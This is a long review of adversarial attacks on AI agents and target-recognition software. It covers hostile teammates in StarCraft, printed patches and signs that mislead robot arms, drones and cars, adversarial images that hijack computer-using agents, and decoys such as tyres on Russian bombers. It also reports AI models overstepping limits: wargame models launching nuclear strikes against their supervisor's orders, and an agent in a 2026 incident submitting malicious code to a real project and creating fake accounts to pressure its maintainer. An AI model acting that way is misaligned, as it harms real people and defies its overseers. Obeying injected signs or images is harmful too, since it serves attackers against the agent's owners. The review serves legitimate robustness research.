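The Stalker left its team at the start of the battle and hid until nearly all its teammates were dead. It then approached the enemy and usually backed away once they could see it, which got it killed. Sometimes it drew teammates away with it. The perturbations occasionally failed to produce the intended action, but the attack quickly recovered. As in the enchanting attack, the attacker planned this behaviour, and the Stalker would not have followed the plan on its own.

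An attacker free to choose any behaviour for this unit thus chose to keep it out of the fight, because of how the game is scored. A Stalker that hides deals no damage, and in SMAC it can't do anything worse to its own side, such as shooting a teammate. If the map had civilians and the score heavily penalised killing them, the same first step would probably learn to make the Stalker shoot them. Because the attack looks for the behaviour that scores worst, its results in SMAC don't show whether an attacker could induce violence elsewhere.

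### Whether the error spreads

The deceived Stalker's team may have lost simply because it was one ally short, rather than because the Stalker misled its teammates. A team of five that loses the help of one member is outnumbered. The team with the Stalker that acted at random won only 3.4% of its games, even though that Stalker wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with a "traitor", a unit whose actions the attacker controls, helps separate the two explanations. Ten Marines trained with QMIX or MAPPO normally beat eleven enemy Marines almost every time. A team of eleven Marines that included a traitor won 6.25% of its games with QMIX and none with MAPPO. The traitor hid behind the others while they attacked, then walked forward to die once they were dead. A traitor therefore appears to hurt a team more than a missing Marine does. The comparison isn't quite fair,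 however, because the ten Marines had trained as a team of ten, while the traitor's teammates had learned to fight alongside ten loyal partners.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack specifically to sway teammates. The attacker controls one agent and leaves the other agents' sensors alone, so they observe the hostile agent accurately. During training, the hostile agent earns

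$$r_t + \lambda I_t$$

where $r_t$ is its reward for harming the team, $I_t$ measures how closely its teammates' predicted next actions match a set of harmful target actions, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A second learning agent picks the targets by trial and error. It sees the whole game but takes part only in training. In battle, the hostile agent relies on its own observations.

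In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the hostile agent split its team into two groups that arrived at different times, so the first group faced the whole enemy force alone. Trained SMAC agents normally shoot one enemy together until it dies, which quickly reduces the fire coming back at them, but these agents shot at different enemies, seemingly at random. There is no sign that they shot more than usual. Scattered fire is inefficient when only enemies are on the map, but it would be more worrying near people the agents should not shoot.

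This attack beat the alternatives in ten of twelve tasks, six in StarCraft and six with simulated robots. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this work doesn't show whether the victims failed because of the hostile agent's influence or because they had lost an ally. But every attack in the comparison gave the attacker one agent, so the loss of an ally can't by itself explain why some attacks did more damage than others.

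The clearest evidence of influence comes from ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The researchers used simulation to train one of them as the hostile robot, then ran each attack ten times on the real robots. Under the new attack, a normal robot left the group and joined the hostile one. Under four other attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Misleading one robot out of nine is a modest effect, but that robot had no fault in its sensors or policy and was never attacked directly.

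### Giving teammates different pictures

An attacker who can alter several agents' observations can also disrupt their coordination, which is the idea behind *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, the team can't concentrate its fire on one target.

The attacker records what the team observes and trains his own network to predict each agent's observation from the others'. The predictions are reasonably accurate because agents in the same battle see many of the same things. He then searches for small perturbations to the observations that make the predictions as wrong as possible, expecting inconsistent observations to lead to uncoordinated actions. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations were enough for a strong attack.

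In two of the six StarCraft battles tested, this attack did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack. It remained strong when the attacker perturbed only half of the agents. Another version, for an attacker who can't read the observations, adds a different fixed pattern to each agent's input. This version worked well in games about collecting food and moving shelves, but in several StarCraft battles it was hardly better than random noise.

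The results are scores, so they don't confirm that the agents in StarCraft chose different targets. The researchers acknowledge that most work of this kind, including their own, judges an attack mainly by how much reward the agents lose. They propose also measuring how long a task takes, and found that food collection took up to 285% longer under attack, but task time doesn't measure aggression. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, which also includes StarCraft battles, likewise measures success by reward or win rate.

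### How far a team's robustness carries over

The StarCraft studies differ in which agents they attack and how, so it would help to know whether a team that survives one kind of attack will survive another. Li, Mao and colleagues examined this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which reports 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drones, traffic lights and electricity networks, but none with combat.

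They found that robustness carried over poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations were disturbed, and teams that coped with small disturbances to every agent could still fail when a single agent was heavily disturbed. A MAPPO team that keeps fighting under Guo and colleagues' attack on observations may therefore still fail when one member is badly deceived. MAPPO did comparatively well against disturbed observations in this study too, but the algorithm it beat was MADDPG, not QMIX.

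The study also measured recovery by starting some runs from the situation an attack had left behind and giving the agents accurate observations from then on. Good performance under normal conditions predicted both resistance and recovery when disturbances were mild, but much less so when they were severe, so a team's record in normal exercises would be a poor guide to how it behaves after a serious deception.

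Saving an earlier version of a policy often helped, because robustness kept changing after ordinary performance had levelled off. The half-trained StarCraft commander, by contrast, resisted attack but played badly. The benefit of saving earlier versions is partly by design, since the researchers chose which version to save using a combined score that included robustness.

### Counting harm separately from reward

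Some researchers train agents with two numbers, a reward for doing the task and a *safety cost* for breaking the designers' limits. A delivery car might earn reward for arriving quickly and incur a safety cost for driving too close to other cars. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* looks for attacks that raise the safety cost without lowering the reward.

The attacker perturbs the observations of some agents in a team and chooses their actions by solving

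$$\max_{\mathbf{a}_M} \; \min_{\mathbf{v}_U} \; Q_c(s, \mathbf{a}_M, \mathbf{a}_U + \mathbf{v}_U)$$

Here $Q_c$ is the predicted future safety cost in state $s$, $\mathbf{a}_M$ is the actions of the deceived agents, and $\mathbf{a}_U$ is the normal actions of the others. The others may notice trouble and correct for it, for example by braking, and $\mathbf{v}_U$ is that correction. The attacker looks for actions whose safety cost would stay high even after the best correction, then perturbs the deceived agents' observations to make them take those actions. The attacker needs access to the agents' policies and to the network that predicts cost.

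One test used six agents that jointly control simulated robot hands. The attacker deceived three of them, with a cap of 0.06. These are the results for agents trained with two safety-minded algorithms, MAPPO-Lag and MACPO:

| Attack | MAPPO-Lag reward | MAPPO-Lag safety cost | MACPO reward | MACPO safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 618.7 | 0.0 | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| Random noise | 597.4 | 0.0 | 497.4 | 128.8 |
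| Largest possible change in action | 614.7 | 0.0 | 507.3 | 97.6 |
| Attack aimed at safety cost | 626.6 | 21.4 | 537.6 | 129.8 |

Changing the MAPPO-Lag agents' actions as much as possible caused no safety violations, but an attack designed to increase their safety cost raised it from 0 to 21.4 and left their reward slightly above normal. An agent that stays safe under a general attack may therefore still be unsafe under one designed to cause harm.

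For the MACPO agents, however, random noise nearly doubled the safety cost, and the deliberate attack outperformed noise only in keeping the reward high. Whether an attacker has to aim at harm to cause it evidently depends on the agents being attacked. The MACPO agents were already violating their limits without an attack, which may explain why almost any disturbance made things worse.

The tasks covered robot hands, a simulated running animal and driving, but none involved combat. The method could still work in a battle if designers gave the agents a safety penalty for shooting at the wrong people.

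### Whether anyone has measured aggression

The StarCraft studies give good evidence that false observations make combat agents less effective. Agents win far less often across different algorithms, maps and kinds of attack. The evidence on how false observations affect aggression is much weaker. The retreat at Fort Irwin and the hiding Stalker show agents fighting less, but both findings come from watching replays, and the attacker chose the Stalker's behaviour. The attack order at step 100 on TigerClaw suggests more aggression, but it is a single example.

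These studies also don't show that deceived agents are safe to be near. The standard maps contain only two armies, already at war. An agent can't hit civilians, break a ceasefire or choose a more destructive weapon. On these maps, an agent that would shoot at anything when attacked looks the same as one that would shoot only at enemies.

Peng and colleagues added neutral units to StarCraft maps as adversaries. These units don't fight, but they learn to move in ways that make one side lose. With them present, the victims' win rate fell from 95–100% to 10% or less on four maps. The main results are win rates, which don't show whether confused agents fire on bystanders. If the researchers kept SMAC's usual actions, which only allow attacks on enemies, the victims couldn't have fired on the neutral units.

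A direct test would need a map with people whom the agents can shoot but shouldn't, and an order to hold fire. The agents would have to learn to use that order well, because if they shot civilians without being deceived, it would be hard to tell what effect deception had. The experimenter could then count shots at civilians, first shots during a ceasefire and pursuits across a boundary, separately from wins. The test should also compare random noise, an attack that only disrupts the favoured action, and an attack that aims to cause shooting. If only the last increased the shooting, the main danger would be an attacker who wants violence. If noise did so too, an attacker who only wanted to disable the agents could unintentionally cause them to kill civilians.

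## Deceived agents built on language and vision-language models

A StarCraft agent can't read, so if someone wrote "retreat" across its map, it would process the letters only as a patch of odd pixels. An agent built on a *language model*, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can respond to the word's meaning. A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text and answers in text, which other software can turn into steering commands or mouse clicks. A *vision-language-action model* outputs a robot's movements directly.

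This gives an attacker two more ways to deceive an agent. Suppose the sentry robot at the gate ran on a vision-language model. A visitor could wear a jacket printed with "security staff" to give it false information, or hold up a placard reading "open the gate" to give it an instruction. The owner's orders and the words in the scene pass through the same network, so the robot may obey the placard. Older attacks, which use patterns that mean nothing to a person, also work on these models.

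### A patch beside a robot arm

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, attacked OpenVLA, an open model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written task. At each step it outputs seven numbers, of which three move the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it. The model picks each number from 256 possible values, and neighbouring values are so close that an attack could make every choice wrong by one value without visibly disturbing the arm.

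The researchers put a small coloured patch in the camera's view and used it for different attacks. One attack pushed the arm's movements as far as possible from the correct ones. Another turned them in the wrong direction. A targeted attack was meant to hold one or more of the seven numbers at zero.

In simulation, the arm failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. The first attack raised the failure rate to 100% when it targeted all three position numbers, and the second raised it to 89.7%. On a real arm, the first attack succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials.

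A simpler attack, which only made the correct movement less likely, also caused almost every simulated task to fail. But the average error it caused along one axis was 14.1% of the largest possible error, compared with 21.0% for the attack designed to cause large errors. Failure rates don't reflect this difference, which matters for the safety of people near the arm.

These were mostly failures of skill. Under the direction attack, the arm moved chaotically and sometimes left the camera's view. The real arm also moved erratically, which Wang and colleagues warn endangers people nearby. The targeted attack caused less erratic movement because it reduced the arm's motion along the chosen axis. It disrupted the tasks least when it blocked a rotation they often didn't need. The main results for the targeted attack are counts of failed tasks, so they don't show how closely the arm followed the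 attacker's target.

### Signs that drones and cars can read

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL 2.5, by putting readable signs in the scene. They tested the models on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, another drone had to find a Santa Cruz police car, and a car had to decide what to do in traffic. The attacker could not touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but knew the model's task and could send it trial images.

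They also printed signs for a small real car with another vehicle parked in its way. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
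| Drive in traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the traffic scenes even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. Similarly, the weak StarCraft commander was hard to mislead because it responded less to what it observed.

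The figures for the real car count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. In a separate simulation of a complete flight, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the other, debris-covered roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

The drone acted skilfully on false information. It still flew and landed competently, and its choice would have been reasonable if the sign had been true. The same is true of the search drone, which picked out a civilian car with "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" written on it.

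In the harder case of the small car, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe. Even a genuine "proceed" sign wouldn't make it sensible to drive into a parked vehicle. The model gave the sign more weight than the danger it had identified, so the car could still drive smoothly but couldn't judge when it should.

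A model's explanation is also generated text, and may not describe what determined its choice. Comparing the model's choices with and without the sign gives better evidence that the sign caused the error. Signs don't always work. In two of the traffic scenes, someone held up a plain sign telling the car to go, and the model still stopped for pedestrians.

### A picture that takes over a computer

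A computer-using agent works from screenshots and controls the mouse, keyboard and programs. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could take control of such an agent by altering an image on its screen. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models, and the attacker needed the models' weights. The altered image looked ordinary to a person and covered about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as a post on a social media page.

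The researchers tried to make the agent either run a short program that would exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's output matched the attacker's text exactly.

An adversarial image made for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair, but never on a different screenshot. Images made to work across many requests and screenshots also worked on new requests and screenshots, succeeding every time when the model always chose its most likely output and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled more freely. They were less reliable when the agent reached the page after several steps. An image made to work on three models failed on a fourth from the same family.

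The outcome was orderly and served the attacker's aim, but as in the enchanting attack, most of the skill came from the attacker. The attacker had written the whole program in advance, and the image made the model reproduce it. If the website had been offline, nothing in the attack would have made the agent look for another.

Aichberger and colleagues chose this method partly because it is more reliable than steering an agent towards a harmful aim and leaving it to work out the steps. They found that agents steered towards an aim often came under the attacker's influence but couldn't write the program the attacker wanted.

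### How often the attacker got something else

Most success rates don't show what an agent did when an attack failed. When a drone has only two roofs to choose from, a failed attack means it landed on the right one. But GPT-4o didn't give the attacker's answer in 18% of the new traffic scenes, and that figure combines cars that braked correctly with any that did something neither correct nor intended by the attacker. Scoring by exact match has the same limitation, because an agent whose output doesn't match the attacker's program may have carried on with its work or produced a garbled version of that program.

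In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changed the robot's written instruction but not its camera input. In one example, the owner wanted a bowl on the stove, but a misspelling of "stove" made the robot put it on a plate. Successful attacks changed 3.4 characters on average.

They tested nine models in simulation, using only cases where the robot could do both the owner's task and the attacker's. The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model. Octo, one of the models, failed the owner's task in 91.5% of cases and did the attacker's in a way that counted as a success in 88.6%. The robot therefore did neither task in at most 2.9% of cases. For the other eight models, this maximum was between 0.9% and 2.8%.

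So a targeted attack can produce very few surprises, but this attacker had the unusual advantage of being able to rehearse on the same model from the same starting position and keep whichever wording worked. The measure also covers only where objects ended up, so a run in which the robot knocked over a glass on the way to the plate would still count as a success.

The robots reached, grasped and carried as usual, and at each step they moved much as they would have if told to do the attacker's task. This is competent failure, because the robots saw the kitchen accurately but pursued the wrong goal. In tests on one model, restoring the instructions by replacing each with the closest known task cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 7.4%, while the robot kept 94.2% of its normal success rate.

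### How well newer models see

Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but they still make visual mistakes even when no adversary is trying to deceive them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, found consistent weaknesses in tasks such as counting and following moving objects.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compared models with people who had seen the same images. At least 85% of the people were right on 518 questions, and eleven strong models were all right on 261 of these. Nine or more of the models were wrong on only two. The models evidently tend to fail on different questions, so an attacker who finds a scene that confuses one model can't assume that it will confuse another. On 18 other questions, all eleven models were right but at most half the people were.

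*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared the kinds of errors recent models made when they answered directly and when they worked as agents over many steps. Across 387 paired tasks, misidentifications of an object, a person or someone's role fell from 181 with direct answers to 147 with agents. Misjudged sizes and distances fell from 137 to 105. But more work on the same image didn't help the models tell things that only overlapped in the flat image from things lined up in space, an error they made 102 times when answering directly and 101 times as agents.

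These errors may reduce the effort an attacker needs to create a false picture, but they may also cause the model to misread that picture. If a sentry mistook a visitor for an intruder, its owner would also have to ask whether anyone had attacked it, since the model could have made the mistake on its own.

### Language models in wargames

Armed forces are interested in using language models for decision support, which means sorting incoming information and suggesting actions to a commander. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a US programme that divides command into sensing, making sense and acting, with AI mainly in the middle step. The programme also covers links to nuclear command and control. An adversary who fed false reports to such a system could mislead the commander through its advice and so affect crises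 between states.

Researchers have used simulated crises to study what language models recommend. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), models played the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each model could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

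All five models tested showed a significant early rise in escalation, which was sometimes sudden and hard to predict. Most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common overall. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers escalated the most.

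Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with twelve later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models readily threatened nuclear attack and often used smaller nuclear weapons, but all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly made its chosen action more severe. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

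None of this shows that deception causes escalation. Rivera and colleagues' models escalated even in games that began without a crisis, so they didn't need to perceive an attack, real or false, to escalate. To measure the effect of deception, an experimenter would have to run the same crisis with true and false intelligence and compare the results, which no well-known study seems to have done.

A model that can't check what it reads will respond to a false report of an invasion as it would to a true one with the same wording, apart from chance. Existing games that begin with an invasion therefore give a rough idea of how a fully deceived model would behave. A real system, though, would have other sources that might contradict the false report, and a person who might doubt it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* points out that a model can't determine by itself what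 is true, or know whether important context is missing.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The experiment varied only the language of the text, so any difference in the models' choices came from that. The missing test could use the same design but keep the language fixed and change one intelligence report, which would isolate the effect of a false fact.

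In the same experiment, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in any wargame may therefore be a poor guide to its advice in a real crisis. The result might also suggest that an attacker could make a model more violent by convincing it that nothing was real.

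### When a false picture may not be the cause

An incident in July 2026 is a reason to be careful with that idea. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

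*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

The obvious explanation is that the model attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, and its written reasoning supports this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated, though the reasons it gave were invalid.

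But Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

Under the earlier definition of belief, the model believed its targets were simulated only if it would have held back after observing that they were real. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it would often have attacked anyway, so a false belief may not have caused the attacks. This evidence is inconclusive, because such answers may not reflect what the model relied on while acting.

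Nobody had deceived the model, so the incident wasn't an attack on perception, but it shows why an investigator can't conclude that a false picture of the situation caused an agent's action just because that picture appears in its reasoning. If a sentry robot shot a visitor and its log described an armed intruder, the investigator would still have to replay the scene with an accurate description to see whether the robot still fired.

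## Camouflage and decoys against automatic target recognition

*Automatic target recognition* is software that detects military objects in sensor data and classifies them, for example as tanks or trucks. Armed forces want it because they collect more imagery and radio traffic than people can examine. An enemy who knows about the software can hide real targets from it or make it report false ones. Hiding a target may prevent a weapon from firing, while a false target may draw fire to the wrong place.

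### What the software examines

In camera images, the software has to find each object and then name it. An attack can disrupt either step, so the software might miss a tank, or find the tank but label it a building.

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes of pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends out. It works at night and through vegetation. Man-made objects usually appear bright because they have smooth surfaces and many right angles, but telling one vehicle from another takes a trained analyst, which makes the job tempting to automate. Software can also identify a known speaker in intercepted radio traffic or transcribe the speech.

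Some missiles also recognise targets on their own. *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (The War Zone, 2024) explains that their infrared seekers compare the scene ahead with stored images. Jamming radio signals doesn't affect these seekers, so a defender has to change how the scene looks in infrared.

### Missed targets and false ones

Camouflage causes *false negatives*, in which the software misses a real target such as a tank, and decoys such as inflatable aircraft cause *false positives*, in which it detects a target that isn't there.

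Camouflage usually leads an attacker to do nothing, because the attacker hasn't found the target. A decoy invites a response, which could be closer inspection or a missile strike. Camouflage is less safe once a missile is in flight, because a missile that fails to recognise its target will still land somewhere. Where it lands depends on what its designers programmed it to do next.

People are also more likely to catch a decoy that fools the software than a target the software misses. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, RAND, 2022) describes a hypothetical force whose software searches all its data while people review only what the software flags. A reviewer would see the decoys but not the hidden tank. Reviewers should easily reject a decoy that fools only software, such as a harmless object with a strange pattern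 on it, but a good inflatable aircraft might fool them too.

Decoys can also produce more detections than the reviewers can check. If the software flags 200 objects a day, of which 10 are real missile launchers, and the reviewers have time to check 40 chosen at random, they will find two launchers on average. Zhang and colleagues note that the force might eventually have to ignore its software. However, it can retrain the software on every decoy that a reviewer spots, whereas a well-hidden tank provides no training data.

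### How much an attacker needs to know

To find out how much an attacker's knowledge matters, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten kinds, such as cars, dogs and ships. It was right 73% of the time. They then altered every pixel with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different amounts of information:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
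|---|---|
| The network's weights | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker left the network nearly useless, since random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that this attacker did well partly because the pictures were so uniform that the attacker's substitute network closely resembled the network under attack. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised the attacked network's accuracy only to 20%.

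The defences tested had drawbacks. An owner can train three networks, each on a third of the data, and replace one if an enemy steals it. But these networks scored only 10–12% against the black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single network trained on all the data. Shuffling the pixels in a secret order made attacks much less effective, but reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

All these attackers edited the images digitally. To do that in a war, an enemy would have to break into the network that carries the images, and with that access he could probably do more damage in other ways. For the rest of the study, the researchers therefore assumed that the enemy must change the object itself or the signal it sends out.

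### A jeep with printed patches

An *adversarial patch*, like the one placed in the robot arm's view, is a pattern calculated to mislead a model when it appears in the scene. An attacker can print one and stick it on a vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. To attack three recognition models, they put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the models, used only printable colours, and made one patch to work at different sizes. In a digital test before the drive, the patches cut detection almost to zero.

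The printed patches had much less effect. Without patches, all three models located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labeled it a building. With patches, two of the models detected it as two separate objects from a height of about 100 feet. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns.

The farther away a camera is, the larger a patch must be to look the same to it. The researchers estimate that hiding something from surveillance aircraft would take patches at least the size of a football field, so the method couldn't hide moving vehicles. The software's owner can also enlarge or shrink each image before analysing it, and a single patch is unlikely to work at every size.

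They also argue that video would expose a vehicle even if a patch worked in 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the software would still recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But this calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The gaps between detections could therefore be much longer, which makes this a weaker argument against patches than the distance problem.

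Distance is a weaker argument against patches when the camera is on a weapon. A surveillance aircraft can stay far away, but an attack drone has to fly up to its target and so may come close enough for a patch to work.

### Radar reflectors and disguised voices

A corner reflector might hide a vehicle from radar, which paint doesn't do. It is a cheap metal object whose faces send radar pulses back to the sensor, where they show up as a bright spot. A foot-wide reflector can obscure nearby objects.

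Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The model's score, which combines finding and naming on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56. The enemy can also tell from a reflector that something man-made is there, and may send a camera to check.

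A transmitter can add noise or false objects to the radar image. This would fool human analysts as well as the AI, because the false information is in the image before anyone interprets it. The researchers conclude that an enemy with such equipment would have little reason to target only the AI.

The paper also compares a calculated attack on voice recordings with three crude ones. The calculated attack adds faint static that makes transcription software write down a phrase of the attacker's choice. In one demonstration, a listener heard "we plan on retreating" but the software wrote "continue forward". The attacks were then tested on another program, which identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese and was normally right 82% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the calculated attack, 75% when the volume was lowered, 56% when ordinary static was added, and 32% when the recording's sampling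 rate was lowered.

This comparison is unfair to the calculated attack, which its inventors designed to change transcriptions, not disguise speakers. Its bigger weakness was that it didn't survive transmission. When the researchers sent recordings by radio, the received audio was too noisy to transcribe, even if they hadn't altered the recording. They add that a newer attack on speaker recognition succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, but mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone.

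The crude methods made the software fail but didn't control what it reported, whereas the false transcription could lead a commander to send forces against an advance that wasn't coming. The calculated attack could therefore be worth the extra effort to an enemy who wants a particular response, if it became practical over the radio.

### Combining sensors

*Sensor fusion* combines information from several sensors. A patch that disrupts camera-based recognition has no effect on radar, so fusion should make both hiding and deception harder. How much harder depends on the rule for combining the information.

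Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently. The table gives his chance of fooling the whole system:

| The system reports a target when | A real target stays hidden | A decoy passes as real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 3% | 66% |
| At least two detect it | 22% | 22% |
| All three detect it | 66% | 3% |

If a system with three sensors reports a target whenever any one of them detects it, a real target must evade all three to stay hidden, but a decoy only has to fool one. A force searching for a valuable launcher might accept that risk and have people check the reports. For a weapon that can fire by itself near civilians, it would be safer to require all three sensors to agree, even though it would miss more real targets.

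Sensors don't always fail independently. Zhang and colleagues discuss the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, radar and LiDAR, but two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote wouldn't have helped.

The car's software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Nobody was attacking the car, but an attacker could exploit the same design by making the classification keep changing, without having to choose a false one. The researchers recommend that software keep tracking an object even when its classification changes.

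### From RAND's conclusion to DARPA's field tests

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An enemy needs a lot of information to design these attacks and has trouble delivering them, and ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better. The researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and think some of the results they read were probably cherry-picked.

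The researchers left decoys for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their reassuring findings therefore apply to missed targets, and provide little evidence about whether an enemy could draw fire onto something else.

Attacks have worked better in later physical tests on civilian systems. As described earlier, printed signs misled a model directing a small car, and mirrors hid a traffic cone from a LiDAR. But these attacks worked at short range, which fits the finding that distance protects surveillance aircraft. They are more worrying for ground robots and low-flying drones.

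The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is running a programme called SABER to test attacks on military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA notes on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and calls the risks "largely unknown". DARPA's view is more cautious than RAND's conclusion, although both rest on the observation that laboratory results may not carry over to a battlefield.

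DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes planned exercises in which a team of attackers must deal with several sensors at once, with different levels of access to the systems, from white-box to "hidden-box". DARPA will judge the team partly by its effect on a human supervisor's decisions. Most of the experiments described so far left out that effect.

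According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the exercises start with ground vehicles and move on to drones. The ground vehicles steer themselves over rough terrain to carry supplies or casualties, so the first results may concern navigation more than target recognition.

In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests. No exercise results seem to be public yet. Participants need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the lack of results isn't evidence that the attacks failed.

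### Tyres on Russian bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. DroneXL (2024), citing *The Barents Observer*, later reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at a base inside the Arctic Circle. The public evidence that the tyres are meant to confuse AI is indirect, though news reports often state this as fact.

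The War Zone's analysis *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* argued that covering an aircraft in tyres could break up its infrared outline and so confuse missiles that match images. The timing fits this explanation, because Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared seekers, and was reportedly also using a Ukrainian-made missile with an infrared seeker.

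In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, Michael Foster, US Central Command's chief data officer, described the Russian tyres but called defeating AI only their "presumed point". Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, agreed that the tyres were the best example of why models need rapid updates.

Moore discussed this again at a think-tank event in September 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she says that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings. She doesn't mention Russia or its intentions in that passage, but The War Zone reported it as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, and The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) attributed the explanation to her.

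The explanation is plausible, and Moore's remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse software, though she gave no test results. Tyres also fit RAND's view that simple methods can be more practical than calculated ones. Putting tyres on a plane requires no knowledge of a model's weights, and a model trained only on bare wings may not recognise the covered plane.

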